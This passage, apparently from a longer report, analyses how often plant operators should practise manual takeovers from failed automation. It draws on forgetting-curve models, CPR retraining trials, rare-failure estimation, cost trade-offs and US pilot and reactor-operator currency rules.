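A plant that adjusts the interval to each operator needs an estimate of how fast that operator forgets. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed the Predictive Performance Equation to estimate this from a person's training record. They based it on an earlier formula in which performance rises with the amount of practice and falls with the time since learning. That formula wrongly predicted better performance after crammed practice than after spaced practice. Jastrzembski and colleagues found that its predictions had a correlation of 0.49 with the results of a 1976 spacing experiment, compared with 0.96 for their new version, which accounted for spacing.

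Collins, Sense and colleagues, in *Parameter Correlations in the Predictive Performance Equation*, set out a later form. It first calculates how strong the skill is:

M = N^0.1 × A^(−d)

N is the number of practice sessions so far, and A is their average age, with recent sessions counting more. The exponent 0.1 is the usual choice. Forgetting follows a power law here. How fast the skill fades depends on d, which in turn depends on the gaps between past sessions:

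d = u + v × the average of 1/ln(gap + 2.718)

If the gaps are in seconds, a gap of one minute contributes 0.24 to the average, a gap of one day 0.09 and a gap of 90 days 0.06. Longer gaps therefore lower d, but most of the benefit comes from not cramming everything into one sitting. A final step turns M into a predicted score between 0 and 1:

P = 1/(1 + e^((θ − M)/σ))

The values of u, v, θ and σ differ from person to person. A computer fits them to the person's past scores, then uses the equation to predict later scores. If the standard is 75 percent, the person is due for practice when M has fallen to θ + 1.1σ. The computer repeats the fit after every session, so the date of the next session depends on the latest score. Under the (P, p) policy, people also practice when they are about to reach a lower limit, but here the limit applies to a predicted score.

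A small change in d can move the predicted date a lot. Suppose a person has had four sessions close together, d is 0.1, and the equation predicts that the person will fall below the standard after 90 days. With everything else unchanged, the date would be 207 days away if d were really 0.095 and 42 days away if it were 0.105.

Early versions of the equation produced a single prediction, with no error range to show this uncertainty. In *Prediction Intervals for Performance Prediction*, Jastrzembski, Addis and colleagues warned that this could mislead people making training decisions, and tried two ways to add a range. The first widened each prediction according to how far the equation had missed past scores. The second divided the typical miss by the average predicted score, then raised and lowered the learning and decay rates by that proportion.

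On records from F-16 teams in simulators, the first method covered more of the actual results but sometimes included impossible scores. The second avoided this, but the proportion ran from 21 to 52 percent across four teams, which would probably leave the date of a future lapse very uncertain. A range built this way also has no stated chance of containing the next score. In data from three-person crews flying simulated drones, the ranges were widest for single crew members, narrower for crews, and narrowest for the average of all crews. Predictions are therefore least certain for individuals, the people who would follow a personal schedule.

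Collins and colleagues later fitted the equation with Bayesian statistics, which can express an estimate as a range with a stated probability. They found that different combinations of the equation's four values that differ from person to person could explain the same record almost equally well, so a high d does not necessarily mean that someone forgets quickly. Their simpler version has two such values and mostly gave narrower ranges. They tested both versions on 61 people learning 30 Japanese words over three weeks, a very different task from running a chemical plant.

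A new trainee has no past scores to fit the equation to. *Using Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling and DataShop to Inform Parameter Estimation* reports that the equation's first predictions are generally inaccurate, and explores using other people's data to improve them. The plant would need to do something similar, because an operator who practices every 108 days produces only three or four scores a year, hardly enough to estimate the equation's four values for that person.

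### Choosing practice by learning per minute

Eglington and Pavlik objected that most advice on spacing ignores how long practice takes. A learner who has half forgotten a word may gain more by recalling it, but is also more likely to fail, and failures take time to correct. They defined the value of an attempt as

p × (gain if right ÷ time if right) + (1 − p) × (gain if wrong ÷ time if wrong)

where p is the chance of a right answer. If right and wrong answers teach equally much but wrong ones take three times as long, easier words give more learning per minute. Words that are too easy waste time too, because the learner gains little from recalling them again so soon.

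The first experiment measured how 132 people learned and forgot Japanese–English word pairs. Eglington and Pavlik fitted a memory model to the results and used it to simulate students who practiced for 22 minutes and took a test three days later. At each step, the student practiced the word with the highest predicted chance of recall below a set threshold. The best threshold was 94 percent, compared with 40 percent in an earlier simulation that did not account for time.

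The second experiment compared five thresholds and a fixed schedule, which repeated each word about every 15 attempts, on real learners. At the final test, learners recalled 48 percent of the words with an 86 percent threshold and 47 percent with a 94 percent threshold. Those with the 94 percent threshold recalled about 40 percent more words than those with the fixed schedule or the 40 percent threshold. Learners with a 98 percent threshold also did worse, presumably because they kept repeating words they already knew. In the simulation, the gaps between repetitions of a word widened automatically under the 94 percent threshold, because a well-learned word took longer to fall below it.

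The exact threshold is unlikely to carry over to a control task. Correcting a wrong answer in the experiment took four seconds, a large share of the time spent on a word. At the plant, most of the $2,000 goes to setting up the session, whether or not the operator succeeds. A failed takeover in the simulator might also teach more than a successful one, especially if an instructor reviews it afterwards. In Eglington and Pavlik's own simulations, high thresholds lost some of their advantage when failures were quicker to correct or taught more. The plant's best schedule happens to let skill fall to 86 percent before the next session, but that figure comes from the cost of accidents, not from the time spent correcting errors.

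The method might be more useful within a session. An operator with one day in the simulator and 20 possible faults to rehearse has a problem much like the word learner's. The trainer could start with the faults on which the operator is likely to improve most per hour, giving extra weight to those that would do the most harm. But faults are less separate than word pairs, since practice on one valve failure probably helps with another. Eglington and Pavlik say their approach still needs testing on material with such connections.

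Classroom evidence also supports personal schedules. Lindsey ran semester-long experiments in which software chose what each middle school student should review. The main experiment split every student's material among three schedules: a personal one, a standard one that reviewed the previous chapter, and one that kept to the current chapter. The personal schedule gave a large advantage on material from early in the semester without harming scores on later chapters.

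### CPR as a test case

Researchers have tested practice intervals more thoroughly for CPR than for any other emergency skill. CPR is easier to study than most manual takeovers from industrial automation because many health workers rarely perform it, a session can take minutes, and a training manikin can score every compression. However, it is also much simpler than those takeovers.

In a 2019 trial by Anderson and colleagues, 167 nurses practiced CPR for two minutes at a time at intervals of one, three, six or 12 months. *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58 percent of the nurses who practiced monthly gave excellent CPR, compared with 26 percent of those who practiced every three months, 21 percent every six months and 15 percent every 12 months.

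The gain per added session stayed about the same as practice became more frequent. Moving from yearly to quarterly practice added three sessions a year and 11 percentage points, or almost four points per session. Moving from quarterly to monthly added eight sessions and 32 points, or four points per session. The basic cost model predicts shrinking gains because it assumes that each session restores full skill, but the nurses were probably still learning to do CPR well rather than maintaining a skill they already had.

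Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020) studied that learning stage in a larger trial, *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*. They randomly assigned 475 students at 10 US nursing schools, all of whom already held a basic life support certificate, to four sessions spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart. At the start of each session, the students performed 60 chest compressions and 12 ventilations (breaths given with a bag and mask) without feedback, and 396 students completed all four sessions. The table shows their average scores on those opening tests, for which the pass mark was 75.

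| Gap between sessions | Compressions, first session | Compressions, fourth session | Ventilations, first session | Ventilations, fourth session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 62 | 90 | 18 | 88 |
| 1 week | 55 | 88 | 16 | 85 |
| 1 month | 55 | 83 | 18 | 78 |
| 3 months | 60 | 81 | 23 | 68 |

The students who practiced daily scored best, but they had practiced only the day before their fourth test, while the quarterly group had gone three months without practice. The scores therefore reflect both learning and forgetting over different gaps. They support close spacing for someone who needs to become competent soon, but they are weak evidence about who would remember more a year later. Oermann and colleagues state that retention was not their focus.

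Reviews of CPR training favor frequent practice but don't identify a best interval. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies* (Gugelmin-Almeida, Tobase and colleagues, 2022) covered 21 studies of retraining in pediatric CPR, with more than 3,000 health workers. Most of the studies used sessions at least once a month, lasting from two minutes to three and a half hours. The studies' designs and measures differed too much to identify an ideal schedule, but the review concluded that even two minutes a month could help.

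In one of its trials, 87 health workers either practiced about once a month with feedback or had conventional training. A year later, 72 percent of the monthly group gave excellent CPR, compared with 20 percent of the conventional group. In another trial, 42 doctors practiced a resuscitation scenario until they had mastered it. The share of those retested who still met the standard was 92 percent after two months, 71 percent after four and 56 percent after six. The implied δ rises from 0.5 to about 1.2, as it would if many of the doctors began well above the standard.

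Better practice scores do not always lead to better performance on patients. The same review describes 253 hospital staff who trained every three months. Their scores on the manikin improved, and those with more sessions kept closer to the recommended compression rate, but the depth of their compressions in real emergencies did not improve. People also do not necessarily practice just because they can. When 920 hospital staff could use a manikin whenever they liked, they averaged about two sessions in four months, and a leaderboard of their scores did not increase this.

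Lee (2026), in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, reviewed 20 studies of CPR teaching published since 2015. Spaced training was generally associated with better retention than a single session. The studies were too different to combine into one estimate, and several had a moderate risk of bias. Lee also writes that the 2020 nursing trial showed better retention after three months with spaced practice than with massed practice. But that trial compared four spaced schedules and reported no such result, so the case for spacing is somewhat weaker than the review suggests.

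Silva and colleagues found no significant difference between practice every three months and every six. Their trial had only 43 medical students, enough to detect only a large effect, and both groups had a median score of 98 percent. The students practiced with feedback, and only the best of up to three attempts counted, so a poor first attempt would not lower the score. They had also performed CPR on real patients a median of two or three times in the previous six months. From the second year, this kind of training cost an estimated $18 per student, compared with $27 for a conventional course. At these prices, frequent practice would be worthwhile under the cost model even if each session prevented very little harm.

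How often people need to practice also depends on the standard they have to meet. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method* cites a suggestion to retrain every 18 to 24 months to keep at least 70 percent of CPR skills. This can be consistent with the evidence for monthly practice, because someone can remember most of a course and still not compress the chest deeply enough.

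### A computed schedule against fixed ones

*Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills* (Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues, 2022) tested the Predictive Performance Equation with the nursing students from the 2020 trial. Researchers randomly assigned the students to practice for another year every three months, every six months or at intervals the equation prescribed.

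The equation scheduled sessions to keep each student's compression score at 75 or above. Students whose scores had not yet stabilized above 75 returned after seven days. The others returned on the day the equation predicted their score would fall to 75, or after six months if that came first. No one had to attend more than ten sessions.

After a year, the students with computed schedules scored about as well on compressions as those who practiced every three months. Both groups scored about a third of a standard deviation better than the six-month group. The computed schedules required an average of 3.28 sessions, compared with four for the three-month group and two for the six-month group. About half the students with computed schedules needed only two sessions, while 14 percent needed five or more. Scores varied less in the computed-schedule group than in either fixed group, so fewer students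 had very poor skills.

This is good evidence that some students needed much more practice than others, but weaker evidence for the equation, because the computed intervals clustered around the seven-day minimum and the six-month maximum. A much simpler rule that brought students back in a week if they failed and in six months if they passed might have worked nearly as well. The trial also could not test whether strong performers could safely wait longer than six months.

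The computed schedules may have outperformed the six-month schedule only because they included more practice. A fairer comparison would give the fixed group the same average number of sessions. The comparison with the three-month group is more informative because the computed schedules used 18 percent fewer sessions. The trial found no significant difference between those two groups, but this does not show that the schedules are equally good.

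The computed schedules did not use ventilation scores. After a year, students who practiced every three months did better on ventilations than those who practiced every six months, while those with computed schedules did not differ significantly from the three-month group. Similarly, a practice schedule based only on how quickly an operator notices a fault could fail to account for a decline in how well they handle it.

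The trial also provides little evidence about the spacing effect. In the months after the first four sessions, compression scores fell among students who had practiced daily or weekly, but not among those who had practiced monthly or quarterly. The monthly and quarterly groups had already gone one or three months without practice before their baseline test, so they had less skill left to lose. According to the paper's abstract, students with longer initial gaps did better on the later test, but the results section reports no significant difference.

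Only 225 of the original 475 students completed the year, mostly because students graduated and moved away. Laerdal, which makes the manikins, funded the study, and three of the five researchers are named inventors on patents for the scheduling software. The researchers reported that scheduling sessions to the exact day was a considerable administrative burden. A plant would have the same trouble fitting each worker's practice dates into a shift roster.

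Independent trials would help, but few researchers have compared computed schedules with fixed ones. Among Lee's 20 studies, from a search up to June 2024, only the nursing trial made this comparison. In *A novel retraining strategy of chest compression skills for infant CPR*, Gugelmin-Almeida, Jones and colleagues (2022) tailored retraining to the competence of 118 healthcare students over 12 months. The study was observational, so it cannot show whether the students would have done just as well on a fixed schedule.

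## Estimating rare failures and the harm of an unskilled response

A plant can calculate the cost of a practice session from its accounts and test its operators to see how fast they forget. It can't measure the failure rate λ or the unskilled-response loss H in these ways, because both describe events that may never have happened there. In the square-root rule, a given percentage error in H or λ matters as much as the same error in the decay rate, but a planner is much more likely to be wrong about H or λ by a factor of 100.

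### What a record without failures shows

Suppose the plant's control system has run for 20 years without a failure. If the true failure rate is λ per year, the chance of this happening is e^(−20λ). At 0.15 failures per year that chance is 5 percent, and at higher rates it is smaller. The 95 percent upper bound on λ is therefore 0.15 per year. For n years without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 0.05.

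Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, state it for n separate trials instead of n years and describe it as very accurate when n is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication to remember the rule. After 100 operations without one, a surgeon can rule out only complication rates above about 3 percent.

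If λ were 0.15, the plant operator should practice every 88 days. But the same record is consistent with a λ below 0.001, at which the operator should never practice. Ruling out rates above 0.001 would take 3,000 years without a failure. A hundred plants could collect that much experience in 30 years if they all ran the same system in the same way.

The bound is pessimistic, so a planner who treats it as a best guess will schedule too much practice. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose the operator must step in only if the control system and an automatic shutdown both fail, and neither has failed so far. If all rates seemed equally plausible beforehand, the true combined rate has less than a 1 percent chance of exceeding the product of the two bounds, so the product is far more cautious than a 95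 percent bound.

Evidence from similar systems elsewhere gives a more useful estimate. If they fail about once in ten years, the planner might count that as ten more years of experience at the plant, with one failure. Adding the plant's own 20 years without a failure gives one failure in 30 years, so λ is 0.033 and the best interval is 195 days. If the plant had had one failure in those 20 years, the estimate would be two failures in 30 years and the best interval would be 134 days. The weight given to the outside evidence is a matter of judgment.

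### How much error the schedule tolerates

Under the square-root rule, practice and lapsed skill each account for half of the minimum yearly cost. If the interval is k times too long, the practice half shrinks by a factor of k and the other half grows by a factor of k. The total is then

(k + 1/k)/2

times the minimum. An interval k times too short gives the same result. Because the interval depends on the square root of λH, a fourfold error in λ makes it wrong only by a factor of two.

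| Error in λ or H | Error in the interval | Yearly cost above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 6% |
| 4 times | 2 times | 25% |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 74% |
| 100 times | 10 times | 405% |

A planner therefore doesn't need to settle whether failures come every ten years or every 20. But a hundredfold error in that estimate would make the schedule cost about five times the minimum.

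Guessing too low costs more dollars than guessing too high, even though the percentages are the same. Suppose the plant prepares for a failure every ten years when the true rate is one in 1,000 years. In the exact model, it pays about $6,800 a year, including the remaining risk, instead of $1,000. If the true rate is one in ten years but the plant prepares for one in 1,000 and never practices, it pays $100,000 a year instead of $13,800. When λ could plausibly be either rate, the planner should lean toward practice.

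Errors in the model's structure can do more harm than errors in the numbers. In *Risk Based Test Interval and Maintenance Optimisation*, Sparre (1999) recalculated the best intervals for four kinds of equipment test at the Swedish reactor Oskarshamn 1 after changing the failure data, the model and the plant's configuration. The intervals were fairly stable overall, but they changed significantly under a different configuration. Uncertainty about how to model the plant, which Sparre explored by leaving out the feedwater system, also seemed to have a large effect.

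### Planning with an uncertain failure rate

A risk-neutral planner, who cares only about average cost, doesn't need to know λ or H exactly. The yearly cost of a schedule is c/T plus λH times the average fraction of skill lost. Because this cost is linear in λH, putting the average value of λH into the formula gives the same result as averaging the cost over every value λH might have.

The average failure rate, λ, can be far from the most likely rate. Suppose a new control system probably fails once in 100 years but has a one in ten chance of being a bad design that fails 0.91 times a year. The average λ is 0.1 failures a year, so the operator should practice every 108 days, as before. A planner who used the most likely rate would schedule practice every 388 days and pay an average of about $24,300 a year instead of $13,800.

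Multiplying the average λ by the average H is correct only if the two are uncorrelated. Suppose a plant is equally likely to have a λ of 0.05 and an H of $500,000, or a λ of 0.15 and an H of $1.5 million. The average λ is 0.1 and the average H is $1 million, which multiply to $100,000, but the average of λH is $125,000. The best interval is therefore about 11 percent shorter than the one calculated from the separate averages.

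Heavy-tailed losses, in which a few enormous losses dominate the average, are a more serious problem. For example, every unskilled response might cost at least $100,000, with the chance of a loss above x dollars equal to (100,000/x)^a. The average loss is then $600,000 if a is 1.2, $1.1 million if a is 1.1, and infinite if a is 1 or less. Even with records of 100 accidents, the standard error on a would be about 0.11, which is too large to tell a moderate average from an infinite one.

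A limit on the loss makes the problem manageable. If a is exactly 1 and no loss can exceed $100 million, the average loss is about $790,000. Raising the limit to $10 billion raises the average to about $1.25 million, which shortens the practice interval by only a fifth. But the limit depends on whose losses count. An owner who would go bankrupt at $100 million has no financial reason to count larger losses, but neighbors who would bear them do.

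Some events both disable the automation and make the operator's task harder. A power surge might disable the control system along with half the instruments. Gan and Gan describe a similar case in automated checking, where a system change disables the checker and also introduces errors. An organization that assumes errors occur at their usual rate during such an outage will maintain too little human skill.

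If nine in ten failures at the plant are isolated, with an H of $500,000, and the tenth comes with a wider disturbance and an H of $5.5 million, the average H is still $1 million. A planner who has seen only isolated failures would choose an interval 41 percent too long, which adds little to the total cost. The content of the sessions matters more, because wider disturbances account for 55 percent of the expected harm, and operators who rehearse only isolated failures may be no better prepared for the disturbances however often they practice.

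Software updates make λ harder to estimate because each one can change it. With quarterly updates, the current version can have at most three months of operation without a failure, and that evidence alone cannot bring the upper bound on λ below 12 per year. Experience with earlier versions is also relevant, since most of the code is probably the same, but the planner has to guess how much weight to give it.

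Updates come on known dates, so the plant can schedule practice around them. If half of all failures happen in the month after a yearly update, and the plant holds four sessions a year, holding one just before the update saves about $1,800 a year compared with ignoring the update.

### Failures in which practice makes a difference

To estimate H, a planner can multiply the damage an accident would do by the difference between a practiced and an unpracticed operator's chances of preventing it. The three failures below are invented. Each happens once in ten years and would cause $5 million of damage if nobody stopped it.

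| Failure | Time to respond | Practiced operator prevents it | Unpracticed operator prevents it | H | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway reaction | 20 seconds | 5% | 1% | $200,000 | 259 days |
| Loss of pressure control | 5 minutes | 90% | 20% | $3.5 million | 57 days |
| Slow temperature drift | 8 hours | 99% | 95% | $200,000 | 259 days |

When pressure control is lost, a practiced operator knows which valve to close first, while an unpracticed one is still looking for the procedure when the five minutes run out. During the temperature drift, both have time to read the procedure, call a colleague and correct a mistake. Practice is worth 17.5 times as much in the first case as in the second, although the accidents are equally bad.

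The runaway reaction has the same H as the drift, but for the opposite reason, since hardly anyone could stop it. Money would be better spent there on an automatic cutoff than on more practice.

Slow failures are probably more common in a plant's records, which can lead a planner to underestimate H. If four in five failures are drifts and the fifth is a loss of pressure control, the average H is $860,000, and the pressure failures account for 81 percent of it. A planner who estimated H from a typical failure would use $200,000 and schedule practice about half as often as needed.

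A slow failure leaves the operator plenty of time only if someone notices it early. If nobody sees the temperature drifting for seven and a half hours, the operator has half an hour left, and skill matters much more. Gan and Gan therefore recommend checking whether a decision would arrive in time, as well as whether it would be correct.

### Limiting the worst case

A planner with no usable estimate of λ can choose the schedule whose worst outcome is least bad. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (J. B. Keller, 1974) derives such a schedule for equipment checks and lets their frequency vary over time.

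*A note on checking schedules with finite horizon* (Viscolani, 1991) restates the cost Keller used. When the equipment fails, the owner has paid for every check so far and also suffers a loss that depends on the time until the next check. That time averages half the interval between checks. The calculation ends once a check finds the failure.

The same reasoning works for practice if forgetting is roughly linear between sessions. When the automation fails, the owner has paid c for each session so far. The operator has lost an average of δ/(2n) of the skill, where n is the current number of sessions per year, so the expected harm is Hδ/(2n). The schedule with the smallest worst case makes the sum of the two the same at every moment, so that no failure date is worse than any other. Over a period of Y years, the number of sessions per year at time t is then

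n(t) = ½ × √(Hδ/(c(Y − t)))

and the worst-case cost is √(cHδY).

For the chemical plant over 20 years, practice sessions are 206 days apart at first. The gap falls to 103 days with five years left and 46 days with one year left. Whenever the first failure comes, the sessions so far plus the expected harm cost about $141,000. If no failure comes, the sessions alone cost about that much. The best evenly spaced schedule, with a session every 146 days, has a worst-case cost of $200,000.

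Sessions become more frequent over time even though the plant is no more dangerous in year 19 than in year one. A late failure comes after the owner has paid for many sessions, so the harm it causes must be smaller to keep the total the same. Most owners would find this a strange reason to train more, and the choice of 20 years is arbitrary. Viscolani found a related problem when the failure probability is known. There may be no best schedule over a fixed period, because the cost of checks does too little to limit their frequency near the end. Capping the total number of checks can ensure that a best schedule exists.

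The worst-case schedule also still requires H and δ. It removes only λ, which a minimum skill standard does too.

Planners usually know something about the chance of failure, even if they can't give a rate. Chipoyera (2017), in *Inspection and Replacement Models for Reliability and Maintenance*, lists models for cases where planners know nothing about the equipment's lifetime, know its average, or know one percentile. For example, an engineer who is 90 percent sure that a device will last five years knows one percentile. Kander and Raviv (1974), in *Maintenance when Failure Distribution of Equipment is Only Partially Known*, assume that one percentile is known and that the device becomes more likely to fail as it ages, and find the schedule with the lowest worst-case expected cost. *Inspection schedules when the lifetime distribution of a single-unit system is completely unknown* (2001) extends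 Keller's approach to checks that take time or give wrong results.

### Near misses, simulated failures and expert judgment

Near misses are much more common than failures, but counting them does not by itself improve the estimate of λ, because the planner must also know what share of them turn into failures. Suppose the plant's control system has faltered and recovered by itself twice a year for 20 years. None of those 40 near misses became a failure, so by the rule of three the share that do could be as high as 3/40, or 7.5 percent. Multiplying by two near misses a year gives an upper bound of 0.15 for λ, the same bound that 20 years without a failure gave before near misses were counted.

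The count therefore helps only if the share comes from somewhere else, such as a larger group of plants. Reporting habits also affect the count, so a plant that starts encouraging staff to report every small fault will seem to have become less safe.

Simulated failures are better suited to estimating H. The plant could simulate a loss of pressure control for ten recently practiced operators and ten whose skill has lapsed. If the true success rates were 90 and 20 percent, the measured difference would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points, or roughly $800,000 on an H of $3.5 million, which is accurate enough to set a practice schedule. For the temperature drift, the true difference is four points and the standard error would be about eight, so the test would show little except that H is probably not large.

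Bainbridge objected that nobody can rehearse an unforeseen fault in a simulator, and the same problem applies to these tests. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in otherwise verified work to measure how well people detect them, but they note that the result applies only to the kinds of error planted. They also warn that if a checker fails because the work has changed, people will face unfamiliar cases, and a test on familiar ones would overstate their ability. Operators who know they are in a simulator may also be more alert than on an ordinary night shift. Simulated failures also don't show how often real ones happen.

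Expert judgment can cover events that nobody has seen or simulated. But experts on rare failures seldom find out whether they were right, and those who know the system best may work for the company that sells it.

The expected-cost calculation requires the planner to average the engineers' failure rates rather than their estimates of the years between failures. Three engineers might expect one failure every 5, 50 and 500 years respectively. Averaging the rates gives one failure in about 14 years and, by the square-root rule, a practice interval of 120 days. Averaging the years gives one failure in 185 years and an interval of 444 days. The most pessimistic engineer's estimate accounts for 90 percent of the average rate, so the planner should spend most of the available time examining that engineer's reasons.

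### When a better estimate is worth buying

An estimate has value only if it might change the schedule. Under the square-root rule, learning the true λH would reduce the yearly cost by an average of

√(2cδ) × (√(average of λH) − average of √(λH))

If H is equally likely to be $500,000 or $1.5 million, this comes to about $480 a year. A $20,000 simulator study that settled the question would take more than 40 years to pay for itself.

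The result is very different if H is probably $100,000 but has a one-in-ten chance of being $9.1 million. Without a study, the plant should practice every 108 days, at an average cost of $13,800 a year. If H were known, the plant would practice every 388 days at the lower value and every 35 days at the higher one, and the average cost would fall to about $7,900 a year. The same $20,000 study would pay for itself in less than four years.

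Extra practice would be a worse use of the money here. Halving the 108-day interval would cost another $6,700 a year and prevent only about $3,500 of expected harm.

A study is less worthwhile when the uncertainty is about λ, because waiting may resolve it for free. In the earlier example, the new control system has a one-in-ten chance of failing at a rate of 0.91 times a year. One year without a failure lowers that chance to about 4 percent, and three such years lower it to less than 1 percent. The plant can start with frequent practice and lengthen the interval with each year that passes without a failure. Research money should usually go to studying H first, because years without failures provide no information about it.

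Many owners can also share one study. The estimate that was worth only $480 a year to one plant would save a company with a hundred plants about $48,000 a year. The vendor of the control system might be even better placed to pay for the study, since all its customers face the same question.

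## Minimum skill standards and legally fixed intervals

A planner who can't estimate λ or H can still set a skill floor, the minimum skill an operator must have whenever a failure occurs. For example, the plant might require that retained skill never fall below 90 percent of its fully practiced level. The practice interval then depends only on how fast skill fades, not on how likely a failure is or how much damage it would do.

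Regulators often require a certain amount of practice instead of a level of skill. US rules, for example, set a minimum number of landings for pilots and shifts for reactor operators. Regulators can easily check whether someone has met such a rule, but it is harder to know how much skill the rule guarantees.

### The longest interval a floor allows

Skill is lowest just before a session. With exponential forgetting it has fallen to e^(−δT) by then, so a floor of f requires e^(−δT) to be at least f. Taking logarithms gives the longest interval the floor allows:

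T = ln(1/f)/δ

With the plant's δ of 0.5, the intervals and their total yearly costs, including the expected loss from lapsed skill, are:

| Skill floor | Longest interval | Yearly cost at that interval |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 37 days | $22,000 |
| 90% | 77 days | $14,600 |
| 80% | 163 days | $14,900 |
| 70% | 260 days | $18,700 |
| 50% | 506 days | $29,300 |

The owner can practice more often than the floor requires. Under the plant's cheapest schedule, a session every 108 days, skill never falls below 86 percent, so an 80 percent floor would not change the interval. A 90 percent floor would shorten it to 77 days and raise costs by about $800 a year.

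Applying a minimum skill standard to a crew as a whole costs much less than applying it to each member. Suppose a plant always has two operators on duty and wants a 90 percent chance that at least one of them could handle a failure. If a freshly practiced operator always succeeds and the two lapse independently, each can go 277 days between sessions when they practice on the same day, or 397 days when their sessions are staggered. Staggered practice would cost about $3,700 a year for the pair, compared with $19,000 if each operator had to stay above 90 percent. These intervals no longer ensure a 90 percent chance if both operators have learned the same mistake.

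### Paying for a floor when failures are rare

A floor requires the same practice however rare failures are, and this can make it very expensive for what it achieves.

| Average time between failures | Cheapest interval | Yearly cost at the cheapest interval | Yearly cost with a 90% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 108 days | $13,800 | $14,600 |
| 100 years | 388 days | $4,100 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 years | Never practice | $1,000 | $9,500 |

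If a failure occurs once every 100 years, meeting the 90 percent minimum costs as much as never practicing. If one occurs every 1,000 years, the plant spends about $9,500 a year on practice to prevent $950 a year in expected harm, or about $10 million for each $1 million loss avoided.

Uncertainty about the failure rate λ is a reason to calculate with the average λ, and doesn't justify a floor by itself. If there is at least a 9 percent chance that the true rate is one failure in ten years instead of one in 1,000, the floor costs no more on average than never practicing. But at 9 percent, practicing every 388 days costs less than half as much as the floor. The floor's advantage is for a planner who has no basis for estimating that chance, or who suspects that the people supplying the estimate want it to be low.

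Gan and Gan note that a minimum for the share of errors people catch doesn't depend on how many errors there are. The minimum therefore still works when problems occur together, as when a system change both disables an automated checker and introduces errors.

Minimum skill standards can also protect people who have no say in the schedule. An owner who bears a quarter of the harm would choose to practice every 229 days, letting skill fall to 73 percent between sessions. An 80 percent minimum would require practice every 163 days. The shorter interval would cost the owner about $340 a year and save everyone else about $2,800.

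Making the owner pay for all the harm would fix the same problem without a minimum skill standard, provided the owner could afford it. In Gan and Gan's example, an organization that bears 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors when its checker first fails, compared with 50 percent for one that bears all of it. They point out, though, that an organization that pays for all the harm can still fall below a minimum standard if it isn't required to meet one.

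Requiring the same minimum skill level for every task wastes money. The plant's operator must also be able to shut the unit down by hand, a skill that is needed once in 50 years and costs $5,000 per practice session. A 90 percent minimum for both skills would raise the yearly practice bill from about $12,100 to $33,200. Almost all of the increase would go to shutdown practice, where each dollar prevents less harm. A regulator could set a lower minimum for the shutdown, but would need a way to choose it.

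Choosing a floor implies a value for λH. For this operator, a 90 percent floor gives the cheapest schedule if λH is about $193,000 a year, and an 80 percent floor does if λH is about $47,000. If one engineer prefers 90 percent and another 80, their estimates of the danger may differ by a factor of four. People may still find it easier to agree on how well an operator should perform than on the odds of an accident, and they can then use the implied λH to check whether the agreed floor is reasonable.

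The minimum standard also has to apply to a skill that improves the outcome enough to matter. Even a practiced operator stops the runaway reaction described earlier only 5 percent of the time, so keeping 90 percent of full skill would guarantee a success rate of just 4.5 percent.

### Why a floor needs a better estimate of forgetting

A planner who adopts a floor no longer needs λ, but the resulting interval is more sensitive to δ. If δ doubles, the interval that meets the floor halves, while the interval that minimizes expected cost shrinks by only 29 percent.

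This matters most when operators differ. For two operators with δ values of 0.1 and 1.2, the cheapest training intervals were 236 and 72 days. A 90 percent skill floor would allow the first operator to go 385 days between sessions, but the second only 32. An owner who couldn't tell them apart would have to train both every 32 days to keep them above the floor.

The shape of the forgetting curve also matters more under a minimum standard. The exponential and power curves that both fell to 60 percent after a year gave similar cost-minimizing intervals, 107 and 84 days. With a 90 percent floor, the longest interval is 75 days for the exponential curve but only 21 for the power curve, because the power curve drops steeply at the start. Practicing every 21 days would cost about $35,000 a year.

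Incomplete restoration also has a bigger effect under a skill floor. If each session brings the operator back to only 95 percent of full skill, the longest interval under a 90 percent floor falls from 77 days to 39. If sessions restore only 90 percent, no schedule can keep skill above the floor. In the expected-cost model, the same shortfall only slightly lengthens the interval.

A cautious planner might set the minimum skill standard a little above the level needed, or schedule practice based on test results rather than at fixed intervals.

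### The rules for pilots and reactor operators

The US federal regulation *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* bars an airline from using a pilot to fly a type of aircraft unless the pilot has made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type within the preceding 90 days. The pilot may make them in an approved simulator, but the crew must run it like a normal flight, without resetting the aircraft to the start of an approach.

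A pilot who lets the 90 days lapse must make three takeoffs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot. One takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must follow an instrument approach to the lowest limit the airline is authorized to use. The check pilot must certify that the pilot is proficient and can require more maneuvers before doing so. A pilot who requalifies this way may be better prepared for an engine failure than one who stayed current with three routine landings.

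The eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* sets the rules for reactor operators. An operator keeps active status by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter (56 or 60 hours). An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant, to regain active status. At non-power reactors, such as those used for research, the minimum is four hours per quarter, and an operator who misses it must complete six hours to regain active status.

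Returning to active status can take fewer hours than maintaining it. An operator who works the minimum all year spends at least 224 hours on shift, while one the plant needs for only a single period each year could let active status lapse and regain it with 40 hours. Few utilities would save much this way, because shifts are normally productive work, but it could suit license holders who mostly work in an office.

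Operators must also take part in a continuous requalification program, in cycles of no more than two years, and pass a written examination and an annual operating test. The regulation lists 27 operations and faults to practice, on a simulator where necessary. Operators practice 12 of them every year, including start-up, shutdown, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the other 15 every two years. The two-year group includes a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction, the item closest to the chemical plant's problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can instead approve a program based on an analysis of the job, and operators who perform poorly can get an accelerated program.

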